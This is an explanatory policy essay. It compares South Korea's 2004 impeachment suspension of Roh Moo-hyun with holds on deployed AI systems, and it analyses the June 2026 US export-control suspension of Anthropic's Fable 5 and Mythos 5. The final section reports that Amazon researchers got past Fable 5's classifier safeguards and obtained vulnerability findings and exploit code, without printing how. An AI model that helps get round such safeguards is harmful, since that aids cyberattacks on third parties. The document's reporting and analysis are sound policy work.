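# Suspending a Deployed AI System Pending Independent Review: What South Korea's 2004 Presidential Suspension Shows

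## How South Korea suspends a president before the trial, and what an AI hold would copy

An interim suspension halts a person's powers, or the operation of a product or system, until the case is decided. An interim suspension of an AI system that people already use is a deployment hold. The policy question is whether an accusation should be enough to start one. A regulator that believed a system had caused serious harm, or was about to, could then stop it at once, and a separate body would judge afterwards whether the regulator was right.

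Once South Korea's single-chamber parliament, the National Assembly, has impeached a president, the president may not use any power of the office until the Constitutional Court rules. In its three rulings on presidential impeachments, the Court returned Roh Moo-hyun to power in 2004 and removed Park Geun-hye in 2017 and Yoon Suk Yeol in 2025. Ohnesorge notes in *Impeachment and the Constitution* (2025) that an impeached US president stays in office while the Senate considers the case, so impeachment there distracts the president but is of limited use for hamstringing the government.

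### From the vote to the ruling

The rules are in the Constitution, the Constitutional Court Act and the National Assembly Act. Article 65 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (1987), as translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI), allows the Assembly to impeach the president, the prime minister, ministers, judges, Constitutional Court justices, members of the election commission and the audit board, and other officials named by statute. The official must have broken the Constitution or a statute while performing official duties. Poor judgment is not grounds for impeachment. In the *Impeachment of the President (Roh Moo-hyun) Case* (2004), the Constitutional Court of Korea declined to consider charges of political incapability and mistaken policy.

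For most officials, one third of the Assembly's members can propose impeachment and a majority of all members can pass it. For a president, a majority must propose it and two thirds must approve it. In an Assembly of 300, that means 200 votes to impeach a president and 151 to impeach other officials.

A South Korean president can lose all power about a day after an impeachment motion reaches the floor, without any committee having examined the evidence. Under Article 130 of the National Assembly Act, the Speaker reports the motion to the full Assembly, which may send it to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee for investigation. If the Assembly doesn't refer it, members vote by secret ballot between 24 and 72 hours after the Speaker's report, and the motion lapses if they miss that window. The French Sénat printed an English text of the Act's impeachment chapter in its report on a delegation's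 visit to Korea in March 2004.

Article 65 of the Constitution and Article 50 of the Constitutional Court Act both bar an impeached official from exercising power until the Court rules, but neither specifies when the bar begins. Under Article 134 of the National Assembly Act, the suspension starts when the resolution is delivered. Most scholars take that to mean when the official receives a copy, according to Asia Economy's *When Does President Yoon's Authority Suspension Begin If Impeachment Is Passed?* Yoon's suspension began at 7:24 p.m., about two and a half hours after the vote, according to The Korea Times' *Yoon suspended from presidential duties after impeachment vote* (2024). Article 134 also bars the authority that appointed an impeached official from accepting the official's resignation or dismissing the official while the case is pending.

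Under Article 71 of the Constitution, the prime minister acts for a president who cannot perform the duties of the office, including one who has been suspended. If the prime minister cannot serve either, the other members of the cabinet are next in line, in an order set by statute. *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, an essay on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, objects that the prime minister is the suspended president's own appointee and in effect the president's "avatar".

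The case then moves to the Constitutional Court. Under Article 49 of the Constitutional Court Act, the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee acts as prosecutor and opens the trial by filing the Assembly's resolution. The Court holds oral hearings and may proceed without a party who misses two successive dates, according to its own account in a 2018 handbook from the AACC, an association of Asian constitutional courts. Under Article 111 of the Constitution, the Court has nine justices. The president appoints all of them, but three must be people the Assembly selects and three must be nominees of the Supreme Court's chief justice. Under Article 113, at least six justices must vote for removal.

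Article 53 of the Constitutional Court Act requires the justices to remove the official when the petition has a "valid ground". Read literally, this would require removal for any breach of law, however small. In the Roh case, the Constitutional Court of Korea rejected that reading as disproportionate and limited removal to violations grave enough to justify it. To decide whether a violation is grave enough, the justices weigh the damage it did to the constitutional order against the effects of removal, which for an elected president include cancelling the voters' choice partway through the term. Removal also bars the official from public office for five years and does not end any separate civil or criminal liability.

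Article 38 of the same Act gives the Court 180 days to rule. Hong, a Korean judge, writes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that this limit is generally regarded as advisory. By Hong's count, the Court took 63 days to rule on Roh, 91 on Park and 111 on Yoon, all well within the limit. Lower-ranking officials wait longer. When the Assembly impeached three senior Seoul prosecutors in late 2024, Asia Economy, in *Is Injunction Possible for 'Constitutional Court Act Article 50' Like the Constitution*, looked at two earlier impeachments of prosecutors, both of which the Court had rejected, and expected a ruling to take at least eight or nine months.

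### Three features of the design

The Assembly accuses the president, but the Court judges the case. In 2004 the Assembly's lawyers argued that an elected parliament should determine how grave a breach was, and that the Court should check only the procedure and whether the alleged breaches had happened. The Court decided the gravity itself. It also held that it could try only the grounds written in the Assembly's resolution, though it may apply other legal provisions to the same facts. An accuser therefore cannot add new charges to justify a suspension it has already obtained.

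Vacancies on the Court weaken this separation. When Yoon's case arrived, the Court had only six justices because the parties in the Assembly had deadlocked over three vacant seats. Ohnesorge puts the quorum for such a case at seven. An earlier ruling, sought by a suspended official who wanted her own case heard, suggested that six could decide. But removal takes six votes however many seats are empty, so all six justices would have had to agree. A full bench of nine can remove a president despite three dissents, while a bench of eight can do so despite only two. Members of Yoon's party then argued that an acting president had no power to appoint justices, which Ohnesorge reads as an attempt to delay the case.

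The suspension also follows automatically from the Assembly's vote. In many countries, a judge asked for an injunction applies a provisional test, quickly weighing the likely merits of the case and the likely harm to each side before the full hearing. Nobody applies such a test before a Korean president is suspended. Roh's lawyers called it an abuse to suspend a president without sufficient evidence and then look for the evidence through the trial. On the related complaint that the Assembly had denied Roh due process, the Court answered that the vote "merely suspends" the powers of a state institution and does not touch the president's rights as a private individual. The due process principle, which entitles citizens to a say before the state decides against them, therefore did not directly apply, and no statute required the Assembly to hear Roh first.

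Legal experts still disagree about whether an impeached official can get any relief before the ruling. The Seoul prosecutors considered asking the Court to block Article 50 temporarily, though Asia Economy thought the request certain to fail. No Hee-beom, a former researcher at the Court, told the paper that Article 50 only repeats the Constitution, so the Court has nothing to judge it against. Cha Jin-ah, a law professor at Korea University, thought an attempt worthwhile because the Constitution's drafters had provided for suspension without foreseeing that a parliament might impeach people purely to suspend them. Cha's argument is stronger for prosecutors than for presidents, because a party with a bare majority can suspend a prosecutor without any votes from the other side.

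Finally, the case can end in only two ways. Under Article 65, the only penalty the Court can impose is removal, and if fewer than six justices vote for it, the official regains every power. The Court cannot reinstate a president on conditions or with some powers withheld. It can find that a president broke the law and still have to restore all the president's powers, as it did with Roh.

### The same roles around an AI system

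In an AI version of this procedure, a regulator or ministry would order the hold, taking the role that the Assembly has in Korea. The reviewing tribunal would be a court or an expert panel whose members do not answer to the regulator and whose seats the regulator cannot leave empty. The hold order would have to state its reasons in writing, as Article 133 of the National Assembly Act requires of an impeachment resolution, and the tribunal would judge only the incident named in the order.

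The two-thirds vote is harder to copy. It is the only substantial check before an accusation suspends a president, and regulators have no equivalent because an agency head or minister can usually sign an order alone. An AI hold that copied the automatic suspension without the supermajority would resemble the Korean rule for prosecutors more than the rule for presidents, and the prosecutors' cases are among those that have drawn complaints of abuse.

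An AI hold could copy the ban on resignation by keeping the case open until the tribunal rules. Otherwise, a developer facing an awkward inquiry could retire the system, declare the matter closed and release a near-identical successor under a new name. A second rule, modeled on the five-year bar from office, could prohibit relaunching a system that the tribunal has ordered withdrawn.

The acting president's counterpart is a fallback model, an older or weaker model that takes over during the suspension. The complaint about the "avatar" applies here too, because a fallback from the same developer may share the training data or safeguards that caused the problem. A competitor's model may not work with the software that customers have built. Korea at least settles the succession in advance. If a regulator did not, each customer would have to find a replacement on the day of the order.

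A strict copy of the South Korean procedure would allow only two outcomes, permanent withdrawal or full reinstatement. That looks needlessly rigid for software, which a developer can return to service with one function disabled or for some customers only. Developers can also change a system during the hold, and the tribunal would then have to decide whether to judge the version that caused the incident or the repaired one.

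### What a hold can reach

An AI model is deployed once people outside the team that built it can use it for real work. A model can be deployed in two ways, and how much a hold can do depends on which was used.

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and customers use it over the internet without having a copy. An order addressed to a handful of companies can therefore stop the whole service, or stop it for one country or one group of customers, and the same companies can switch it back on if the tribunal lifts the order. The order cannot recall what the model has already produced, such as program code that customers have installed. Stopping a model instantly may also do damage if it is working as an agent, carrying out a long task with little supervision, and is cut off halfway through a change to a database. A sensible order would leave a short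 time for winding down.

The developer of a downloadable model publishes its weights, the numbers the model acquired in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can then run the model without contacting the developer. A hold can still make the developer take down the files, and within the regulator's jurisdiction it can bind download sites and commercial hosts and forbid businesses to use the model in their products. But copies on private machines and in other countries keep running, as do versions modified by other people, who may have trained the safeguards out. The Korean suspension is so complete partly because it has to stop only one person from exercising the president's powers.

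### The two errors

A decision about a hold can go wrong by halting a safe system or by leaving a dangerous one running. An automatic rule like South Korea's nearly eliminates the second error once there is an accusation, at least for hosted models, but accepts more of the first. The American rule for presidents accepts more of the second error to reduce the first. Which rule is better for AI depends on how much harm each error does and how likely the accusation is to be right. The harms of the two errors determine a break-even probability, the chance of danger at which suspending a system and leaving it running have the same expected harm.

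A suspension is mistaken if the authority would not have imposed it had it known the final finding. This can happen even when the accusation is true, as in Roh's case, where the Court found that he had broken the law. Similarly, a regulator might correctly identify a defect in an AI system and suspend it, but the review could then find the defect too minor to justify taking the whole service away from its users.

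A hold is less effective for downloadable models. Even a justified hold leaves much of the danger in place, because the people most likely to misuse the model are the least likely to delete their copies, and a mistaken hold still hurts the businesses that obey it. Delay also does more harm, since people download more copies each day before the order and no later ruling can retrieve them. These are reasons to act early, or to examine the model before its developer publishes the weights.

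Review also exposes wrongful suspensions much better than failures to suspend. Each suspension goes to the tribunal, so a regulator that halts safe systems will build up a public record of reversals. A failure to suspend a dangerous system never reaches the tribunal, and it comes to light only if the system causes harm and someone traces the harm back to it.

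## The suspension and reinstatement of Roh Moo-hyun in 2004

Roh Moo-hyun became president in February 2003 with few allies in the National Assembly, and he lost more when his Millennium Democratic Party split that autumn. His supporters founded the Uri Party, which had 47 seats, and the 63 members who stayed behind resented him, according to *Korean Constitutional Court and Constitutionalism in Political Dynamics* by Jin Wook Kim (2018), who worked at the Constitutional Court's research institute. Those 63 members and the opposition Grand National Party, which held 149 seats, together had more than two thirds of the Assembly, enough to suspend the president if they voted together.

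The opposition had been talking about impeaching Roh for months. *Court in a Political Conflict* (Lin 2009) reports that some members raised impeachment in April 2003 over his choice of intelligence chief, and that the Grand National Party threatened it in June over a remark he made in Japan about legalizing the Communist Party. From September on, the opposition came up with a new reason every month. This history gives some support to Roh's later complaint that his opponents were abusing the procedure, but it doesn't make the charges they finally chose false.

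### From the warning to the vote

A general election was due on April 15, 2004. In February, Roh twice told journalists that he hoped voters would back the Uri Party. At a press conference broadcast nationwide on February 24, he said he would like to do "anything that is legal" to win votes for the party. The opposition complained to the National Election Commission, the constitutional body that supervises elections. On March 3, the commission told Roh in a letter that his remarks had broken the election law and asked him to stay neutral.

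Roh's office replied the next day that the decision was "not convincing" and that the election law was left over from a time when presidents used state power to win elections. The opposition demanded an apology and, when none came, started the impeachment process on March 9, according to *The Judicialization of Politics in Korea* (Jonghyun Park, 2008). On March 11, Roh said at another press conference that the commission had not persuaded him.

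The motion would lapse if the Assembly did not vote by the end of March 12, so Uri members occupied the Speaker's podium for three days to block a vote. The Speaker moved the session from the afternoon to the morning without consulting them. Lin writes that the Speaker then expelled the 47 Uri members from the vote, but the Constitutional Court of Korea, relying on the Assembly's minutes, found that the Speaker had two or three times urged everyone who had not yet voted to do so. The motion passed with the votes of 193 of the 271 members, 12 more than it needed. No committee had investigated the charges. Members received them in print, held no debate, and voted once on all the charges together.

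Roh's powers passed the same day to the prime minister, Goh Kun, a former mayor of Seoul who had also been prime minister in the 1990s. Goh was acting president until the Court ruled.

### An election during the suspension

The general election went ahead five weeks into the suspension, and the impeachment became a main issue. About seven in ten Koreans opposed the impeachment, by Kim's account, and large crowds protested. The Uri Party rose from 47 seats to 152 out of 299, a majority. The Grand National Party fell to 121 and the Millennium Democratic Party fell from 63 to 9. The Uri Party asked the Grand National Party to withdraw the impeachment, but it refused and waited for the Court's ruling.

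Lawyers were more divided than voters. The Korea Bar Association announced that there were no constitutional grounds for impeaching Roh, and the Seoul Bar Association and four other local associations objected to the announcement. Many of the objectors thought lawyers should stay out of a political dispute. Park cites a March 2004 survey of law professors in which around 70 percent called the motion unreasonable, but only 56 percent expected the Court to overturn it.

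The justices therefore knew the voters' opinion a month before they ruled. They said the election result had no bearing on the case, and their written reasons don't rely on it. Park thinks they could not help taking it into account. If Park is right, the reinstatement is weaker evidence that the Assembly had misjudged the breaches, since the justices also had a political reason to reinstate Roh. A tribunal reviewing an AI system's suspension could face similar pressure from millions of users who want their service back.

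### The charges and the findings

The Assembly accused Roh of undermining law and order, corruption, and mismanaging the country. Lin counts 21 charges under these three headings. The Court upheld three complaints, all about statements by Roh or his office, and rejected the rest.

The Court's best-known finding was that Roh had violated Article 9 of the election act, which forbids public officials to exert undue influence on an election. Roh's lawyers argued that the article could not cover a president, who may belong to a party and take part in its activities. The Court held that it covers every public official except members of the national and local legislatures, and that it applies especially strictly to the president because the president is responsible for a fair election. Roh had spoken as president, about two months before polling day, and had used the influence of his office to support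 one party. The Court found that he had not broken the separate ban on campaigning by officials, because campaigning requires identifiable candidates and the parties had not yet chosen theirs. He had also been answering reporters' questions, which the Court took as a sign that he had not planned to campaign.

The Court found that Roh's reply to the election commission breached the president's duty to uphold the Constitution. A president who dislikes a statute can propose an amendment. The Court held that Roh showed disrespect for the law and set a bad example for other officials and citizens by publicly attacking its legitimacy after being warned for breaking it. Roh's press secretary had delivered the statement, but Roh had approved it, and the Court treated it as his own act.

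The third breach came in October 2003, when Roh told the Assembly that he would put his presidency to a national vote of confidence. One of his aides was suspected of taking secret funds at the time. Article 72 of the Constitution allows a president to hold referendums on important policies. The Court held that confidence in a president is not a policy and that only an election can decide it. Roh never held the referendum, but proposing it was enough to constitute a breach.

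Several other complaints under the law-and-order heading failed. Roh had appointed an intelligence chief against the Assembly's advice and had been slow to act on its call to dismiss a minister, but neither the advice nor the call was binding. His open letter comparing certain politicians to weeds was permissible political comment. The charge that he had threatened voters contained no specific facts.

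The Court rejected the corruption charges. The Constitution allows impeachment only for acts in office, and most of the alleged payments, including illegal donations to Roh's election campaign, dated from before his inauguration on February 25, 2003, so the Court did not examine whether he had been involved in them. Some of his aides were accused of taking money after the inauguration, but no evidence showed that Roh had ordered or helped them to do so. Roh had also promised to leave politics if his campaign's illegal funds exceeded a tenth of the Grand National Party's, and the Assembly alleged that they had reached a seventh. The Court regarded the promise as a political and moral matter with no legal force.

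The Court ruled that it could not review the mismanagement charge. The constitution requires a president to perform the office faithfully, but the justices held that no court can enforce that duty, so an impeachment trial cannot review incompetence or bad policy. They added that household debt and youth unemployment had risen, but that it would be irrational to hold Roh entirely responsible.

### How the Court weighed the breaches

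The Court found three breaches and then had to decide whether any of them was a grave violation, meaning one whose harm to the constitutional order outweighed the effect of removal. Removing a president always has a large effect because it cancels the voters' choice, interrupts the work of the office, and may set supporters and opponents against each other. Removing other officials does less damage, so even a relatively minor breach may be enough to justify it.

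The Court said that removing a president would be justified in two situations. In one, the president has actively attacked the "basic order of free democracy", which for the Court included human rights, the separation of powers, independent courts and free elections. In the other, the president has betrayed the people's trust so badly that the voters' mandate should end before the term does. The Court's examples include bribery, embezzlement, using state agencies to oppress citizens and rigging an election.

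Roh's breaches did not meet this standard. He had made the election remarks in answer to questions and had not used state agencies to help the Uri Party. The line between a president's permitted opinions and forbidden influence was also unclear at the time. His attack on the election law was a reaction to the commission's warning. The Court did not consider it trivial, coming from a president, but found no intention to reject the rule of law. He had proposed the referendum without trying to force it through, and scholars disagreed about whether Article 72 allowed one. On May 14 the Court rejected the petition, and Roh returned to work after 63 days.

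The Court weighed the seriousness of Roh's remarks against the harm of removing him only at this last stage, so the weighing played no part in the suspension. On March 12, nobody had to show that the remarks were serious enough to justify taking away his powers, even temporarily. Yet the interruption of the president's work, which the Court later counted as a reason against removal, began that day.

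A judge could have considered the case much earlier. Roh and his office had made the statements in public, so no trial was needed to establish what they had said. The open questions were whether he had broken the law and, if so, how seriously. A quick answer to the legal question might well have been wrong, because whether the neutrality rule covers a president was a new and difficult question. But a judge could have assumed that all three breaches were real and still doubted that they could ever justify removal.

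### Suspension before investigation

Roh's lawyers complained that the Assembly had suspended him first and looked for evidence afterwards. They also challenged the vote itself. Two parties had threatened to expel members who stayed away, and members had voted without closing the curtain of the booth, some of them showing their ballots to party whips.

The Court held that none of this invalidated the impeachment. It agreed that the Assembly should ideally investigate first, but the National Assembly Act makes this optional. The Court also considered debate before the vote and a separate vote on each charge desirable, though no law required them. It found that the threats of expulsion were acceptable party discipline and left the open ballots for the Assembly to deal with. Lin concludes that the Court placed almost no procedural limits on impeachment. The law on investigations has not changed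 since. In its 2025 ruling on Yoon Suk Yeol (printed in Korean by the Korean Herald), the Court again held that the Assembly may impeach without a committee inquiry.

Roh also complained that the Assembly gave him no formal notice of the charges and no chance to answer them. The Court replied that due process did not directly apply, because the vote had suspended an institution's powers rather than a citizen's rights. That reasoning would be hard to extend to an AI developer, which is a private company with its own property and contracts at stake.

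Jongcheol Kim (2004), in *What Does the Korean Constitutional Court Miss or Misunderstand*, rejects the Court's answer. Kim argues that the Assembly should have considered each charge separately because impeachment opens a kind of trial that can end a presidency. The single vote also makes it unclear why the members suspended Roh. Some may have cared mainly about the alleged corruption and others about the economy. Nobody can know whether 181 of them would have suspended him over the election remarks alone, and the Court found violations only in those remarks and the two other statements.

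### A true accusation of a minor breach

The 63-day suspension had a factual basis. Roh had said what the Assembly accused him of saying, and the Court found that he had broken the law in three respects. The Assembly did not have adequate evidence for its claim that he had directed his aides' corruption in office, and if that had been the only charge, the suspension would have been unfounded. The suspension was mistaken because the breaches were too slight for removal, but it was lawful throughout because the Court upheld the vote that had started it.

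False accusations and true but minor ones call for different safeguards. An investigation before the vote could have shown how weak the evidence on the aides was, but it would have helped much less with the election remarks, because nobody disputed their wording. A threshold of seriousness could have helped with the remarks. If the Assembly had been allowed to suspend a president only for conduct that would justify removal if proved, it would have had to drop the remarks and rely on the corruption charges, which an investigation could have tested.

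A regulator can make either mistake with an AI system. It may blame a model for damage that a customer's own software caused. Better investigation would prevent that mistake. Or it may correctly find that a model gave some users forbidden advice, then shut the model down for everyone even though the fault was small and easy to contain. To avoid the second mistake, the regulator would need a rule on how serious a fault must be to justify a hold, because more evidence about what happened would not correct the decision.

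### Criticism of the ruling

Scholars have disputed both parts of the Court's conclusion, that Roh broke the law and that his breaches were minor. Jongcheol Kim agrees that Roh deserved reinstatement but thinks he broke no law. Kim argues that a president needs support in the legislature to carry out the program voters chose, and may therefore ask them to elect allies. Misusing government agencies to win an election would be different, but the case was about speeches. In Kim's view, a president may also criticize a statute or another public body's decision. Jin Wook Kim reports that political scientists have objected that, if neutrality means what the Court said, Korea should have impeached every earlier president too.

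The referendum finding is especially awkward because the Court had already considered the same proposal. In November 2003 it dismissed a citizens' challenge to Roh's plan by five votes to four, because he had announced a political plan but not yet exercised any public power. Jongcheol Kim and Lin both think this contradicts the impeachment ruling. The two decisions can be reconciled, since a citizen's complaint requires an exercise of public power, while an impeachment requires a breach of duty in office. Still, it is odd that the Court found the announcement unconstitutional in May 2004 after ruling that citizens could not challenge it. If the critics are right on all three findings, the accusation had no legal basis, which strengthens the case that the suspension was a mistake.

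By contrast, Lin argues that the Court invented the gravity requirement, which appears nowhere in the Constitution, to save Roh's presidency. Jin Wook Kim asks why the Court treated breaches of the Constitution like breaches of ordinary statutes, when one might presume that any breach of the Constitution is grave. Kim also argues that the Court defined the constitutional order too narrowly and did not explain why it required a willful attack on that order. The justices stated, without giving reasons, that Roh had not betrayed the public's trust. If any breach of the Constitution were presumed grave, two of the three breaches might have justified removal, and the suspension would not have been a mistake.

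The Court could hardly have avoided setting some limit on removal, since without one it would have had to remove an elected president for answering reporters' questions. The complaint that the test is vague is more convincing. Norseth (2025) writes that the test leaves room for political interpretation. Vagueness is also a practical problem for whoever orders a suspension, because they cannot predict whether it will survive review without knowing what the tribunal will consider grave.

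According to Lee (2005), in *Law, Politics, and Impeachment*, the case was the first in modern constitutional history in which a court reinstated a president whom a legislature had impeached. In a blog post, *Impeachment of Roh Moo-hyun*, Lee points out that the justices could have reached the same result by finding a defect in the chaotic vote or by holding that Roh had broken no law. Instead, they accepted the vote as valid, found that Roh had broken the law, and overruled the Assembly on how serious the breaches were. Lee finds it extraordinary, at least from an American perspective, that unelected judges can overturn an elected body's judgment on that question, and suggests that the justices may have wanted to acknowledge that Roh had behaved improperly. Their choice made the outcome more informative, because if the Court had dismissed the case over the voting procedure, the public would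 never have learned whether it considered the accusation true.

Jin Wook Kim offers a more political explanation, that a young court in a constitutional crisis gave something to each side. The Assembly got its findings of illegality and Roh got his office back. Kim considers this compromise wise, but it means the finding of "true but minor" may partly reflect what the Court could say without too much political risk, and not only what the justices thought of the remarks.

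The Court did not reveal how the justices had voted, only that fewer than the required six had favored removal. The Constitutional Court Act made deliberations secret, and its exceptions allowing justices to publish separate opinions did not cover impeachment. The Court also recorded the opposing view that the secrecy applied to the discussion and not to the justices' final opinions. Park writes that the decision was not unanimous and that the Court feared a published dissent would prolong the confrontation. Jin Wook Kim says that a reporter who covered the case later wrote that three justices had thought the breaches grave enough for removal.

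If the reporter is right, most of the judges thought Roh should stay in office. But removal required six of the nine votes, so he would have been reinstated even if five judges had wanted him out. A reinstatement alone therefore doesn't prove that most of the judges disagreed with the accuser.

The secrecy has since ended. When the Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it published supplementary opinions under individual justices' names, as Asia Business Daily (2025) reported.

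## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models that the American company Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off worldwide that evening, and Fable 5, the version meant for general use, was unavailable to the public until July 1. This is the closest AI counterpart to Roh's suspension because the government acted on a report of a fault before anyone had settled how serious the fault was.

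Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. That model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which makes it useful to people who defend computer systems and to people who attack them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

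Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that seem to seek or give help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, outside organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had said at the launch that it expected people to find narrower jailbreaks.

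### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

The complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night, June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times beforehand and that the government had not objected.

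Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic left them running. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

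In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The restriction applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter.

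Americans lost access to the models even though Lutnick's order did not bar them from using them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by shutting out everyone. Anthropic described this as recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Customers could still use its older models. A few days' notice might have let Anthropic build a nationality check and keep serving Americans, but foreign users would have kept access in the meantime.

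### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department acted under export control law, which lets the government restrict what American companies send abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately notify a company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the requirement applies at once and that BIS does not have to publish a draft rule for comment first.

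BIS usually aims these letters at sales to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) cites, for example, letters restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese companies that might be involved in weapons programs. Such letters often precede a public rule. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national and products that had faced no export restrictions before.

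Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a provision of the export regulations that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for that worry, but it knows of no precedent for using the provision to require a license worldwide, whatever the user's country or purpose.

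### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lawyers also doubted that letting someone use a hosted model is an export. An export usually involves sending something out of the country. Under the regulations, a company also makes a "deemed export" if it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. A Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers, not its technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology.

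BIS had taken a narrower view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, when it told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover it. But legislators sometimes pass a bill only to settle a disputed point, so the advisory opinions are probably better evidence.

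Among other replies, the government could argue that access might amount to a release if enough of it lets a foreign laboratory copy the model's abilities. The laboratory could do this through distillation, sending the model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy from the same regulations, which exclude object code (the form of a program that computers run) from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Laboriously reconstructing a model from its answers seems no different.

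Rozenshtein finds it arguable that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to develop cyberattack tools. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. The models' weights are the easiest part to classify as technology, but ordinary users never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that controlling the weights would mainly shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.

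Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, called the legal framework at least "facially plausible". The Harvard essay, which examines the published text, describes the order's legal backing as novel and uncertain. These doubts are about the government's authority and would remain even if Fable 5 had been dangerous. In Roh's case the authority was never in question, because the Constitution suspends an impeached president.

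### Who checked the order

Lutnick could issue the order without consulting any other department. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications, but the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that "is informed" letters do not need their approval and that no such review took place in this case (S&P Global, July 2026). Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member pressed him on whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center.

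CAISI could not have examined Amazon's findings for long, since less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter. The government has not published any assessment made before the order. The National Assembly had not investigated the charges against Roh either, but it needed a two-thirds vote to impeach him.

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the federal government in Washington over the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond the export control statute and that Fable 5's answers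 are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some of the president's emergency powers over trade.

The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, before the court had ruled on it. The withdrawal gave Legion most of what it wanted but didn't settle whether the department had the authority to issue the order. American courts usually decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force, although they make exceptions when the government could easily reinstate it. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that, in a separate case, a nonprofit ethics watchdog sued for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for advanced models.

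### The government's account

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers and former White House "AI czar", gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post on X on June 13. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" issued the order, according to the post as summarized in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

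Sacks thought that a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, after it had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He also wrote that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the flaw instead of dismissing it as isolated.

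Sacks said his post reflected what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government, so parts of it are second-hand. According to a Semafor report relayed by Tom's Hardware, a source said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the suspicion contributed to the order. If it did, patching the jailbreak would have addressed only part of the government's concern. In Korea, by contrast, the Constitutional Court holds the accuser to the grounds in the impeachment resolution.

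Some observers suspected retaliation. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. Amazon's role is some evidence against pure retaliation, since Amazon had a large investment in Anthropic to lose, but officials may still have treated Anthropic more harshly than they would have treated a company they liked.

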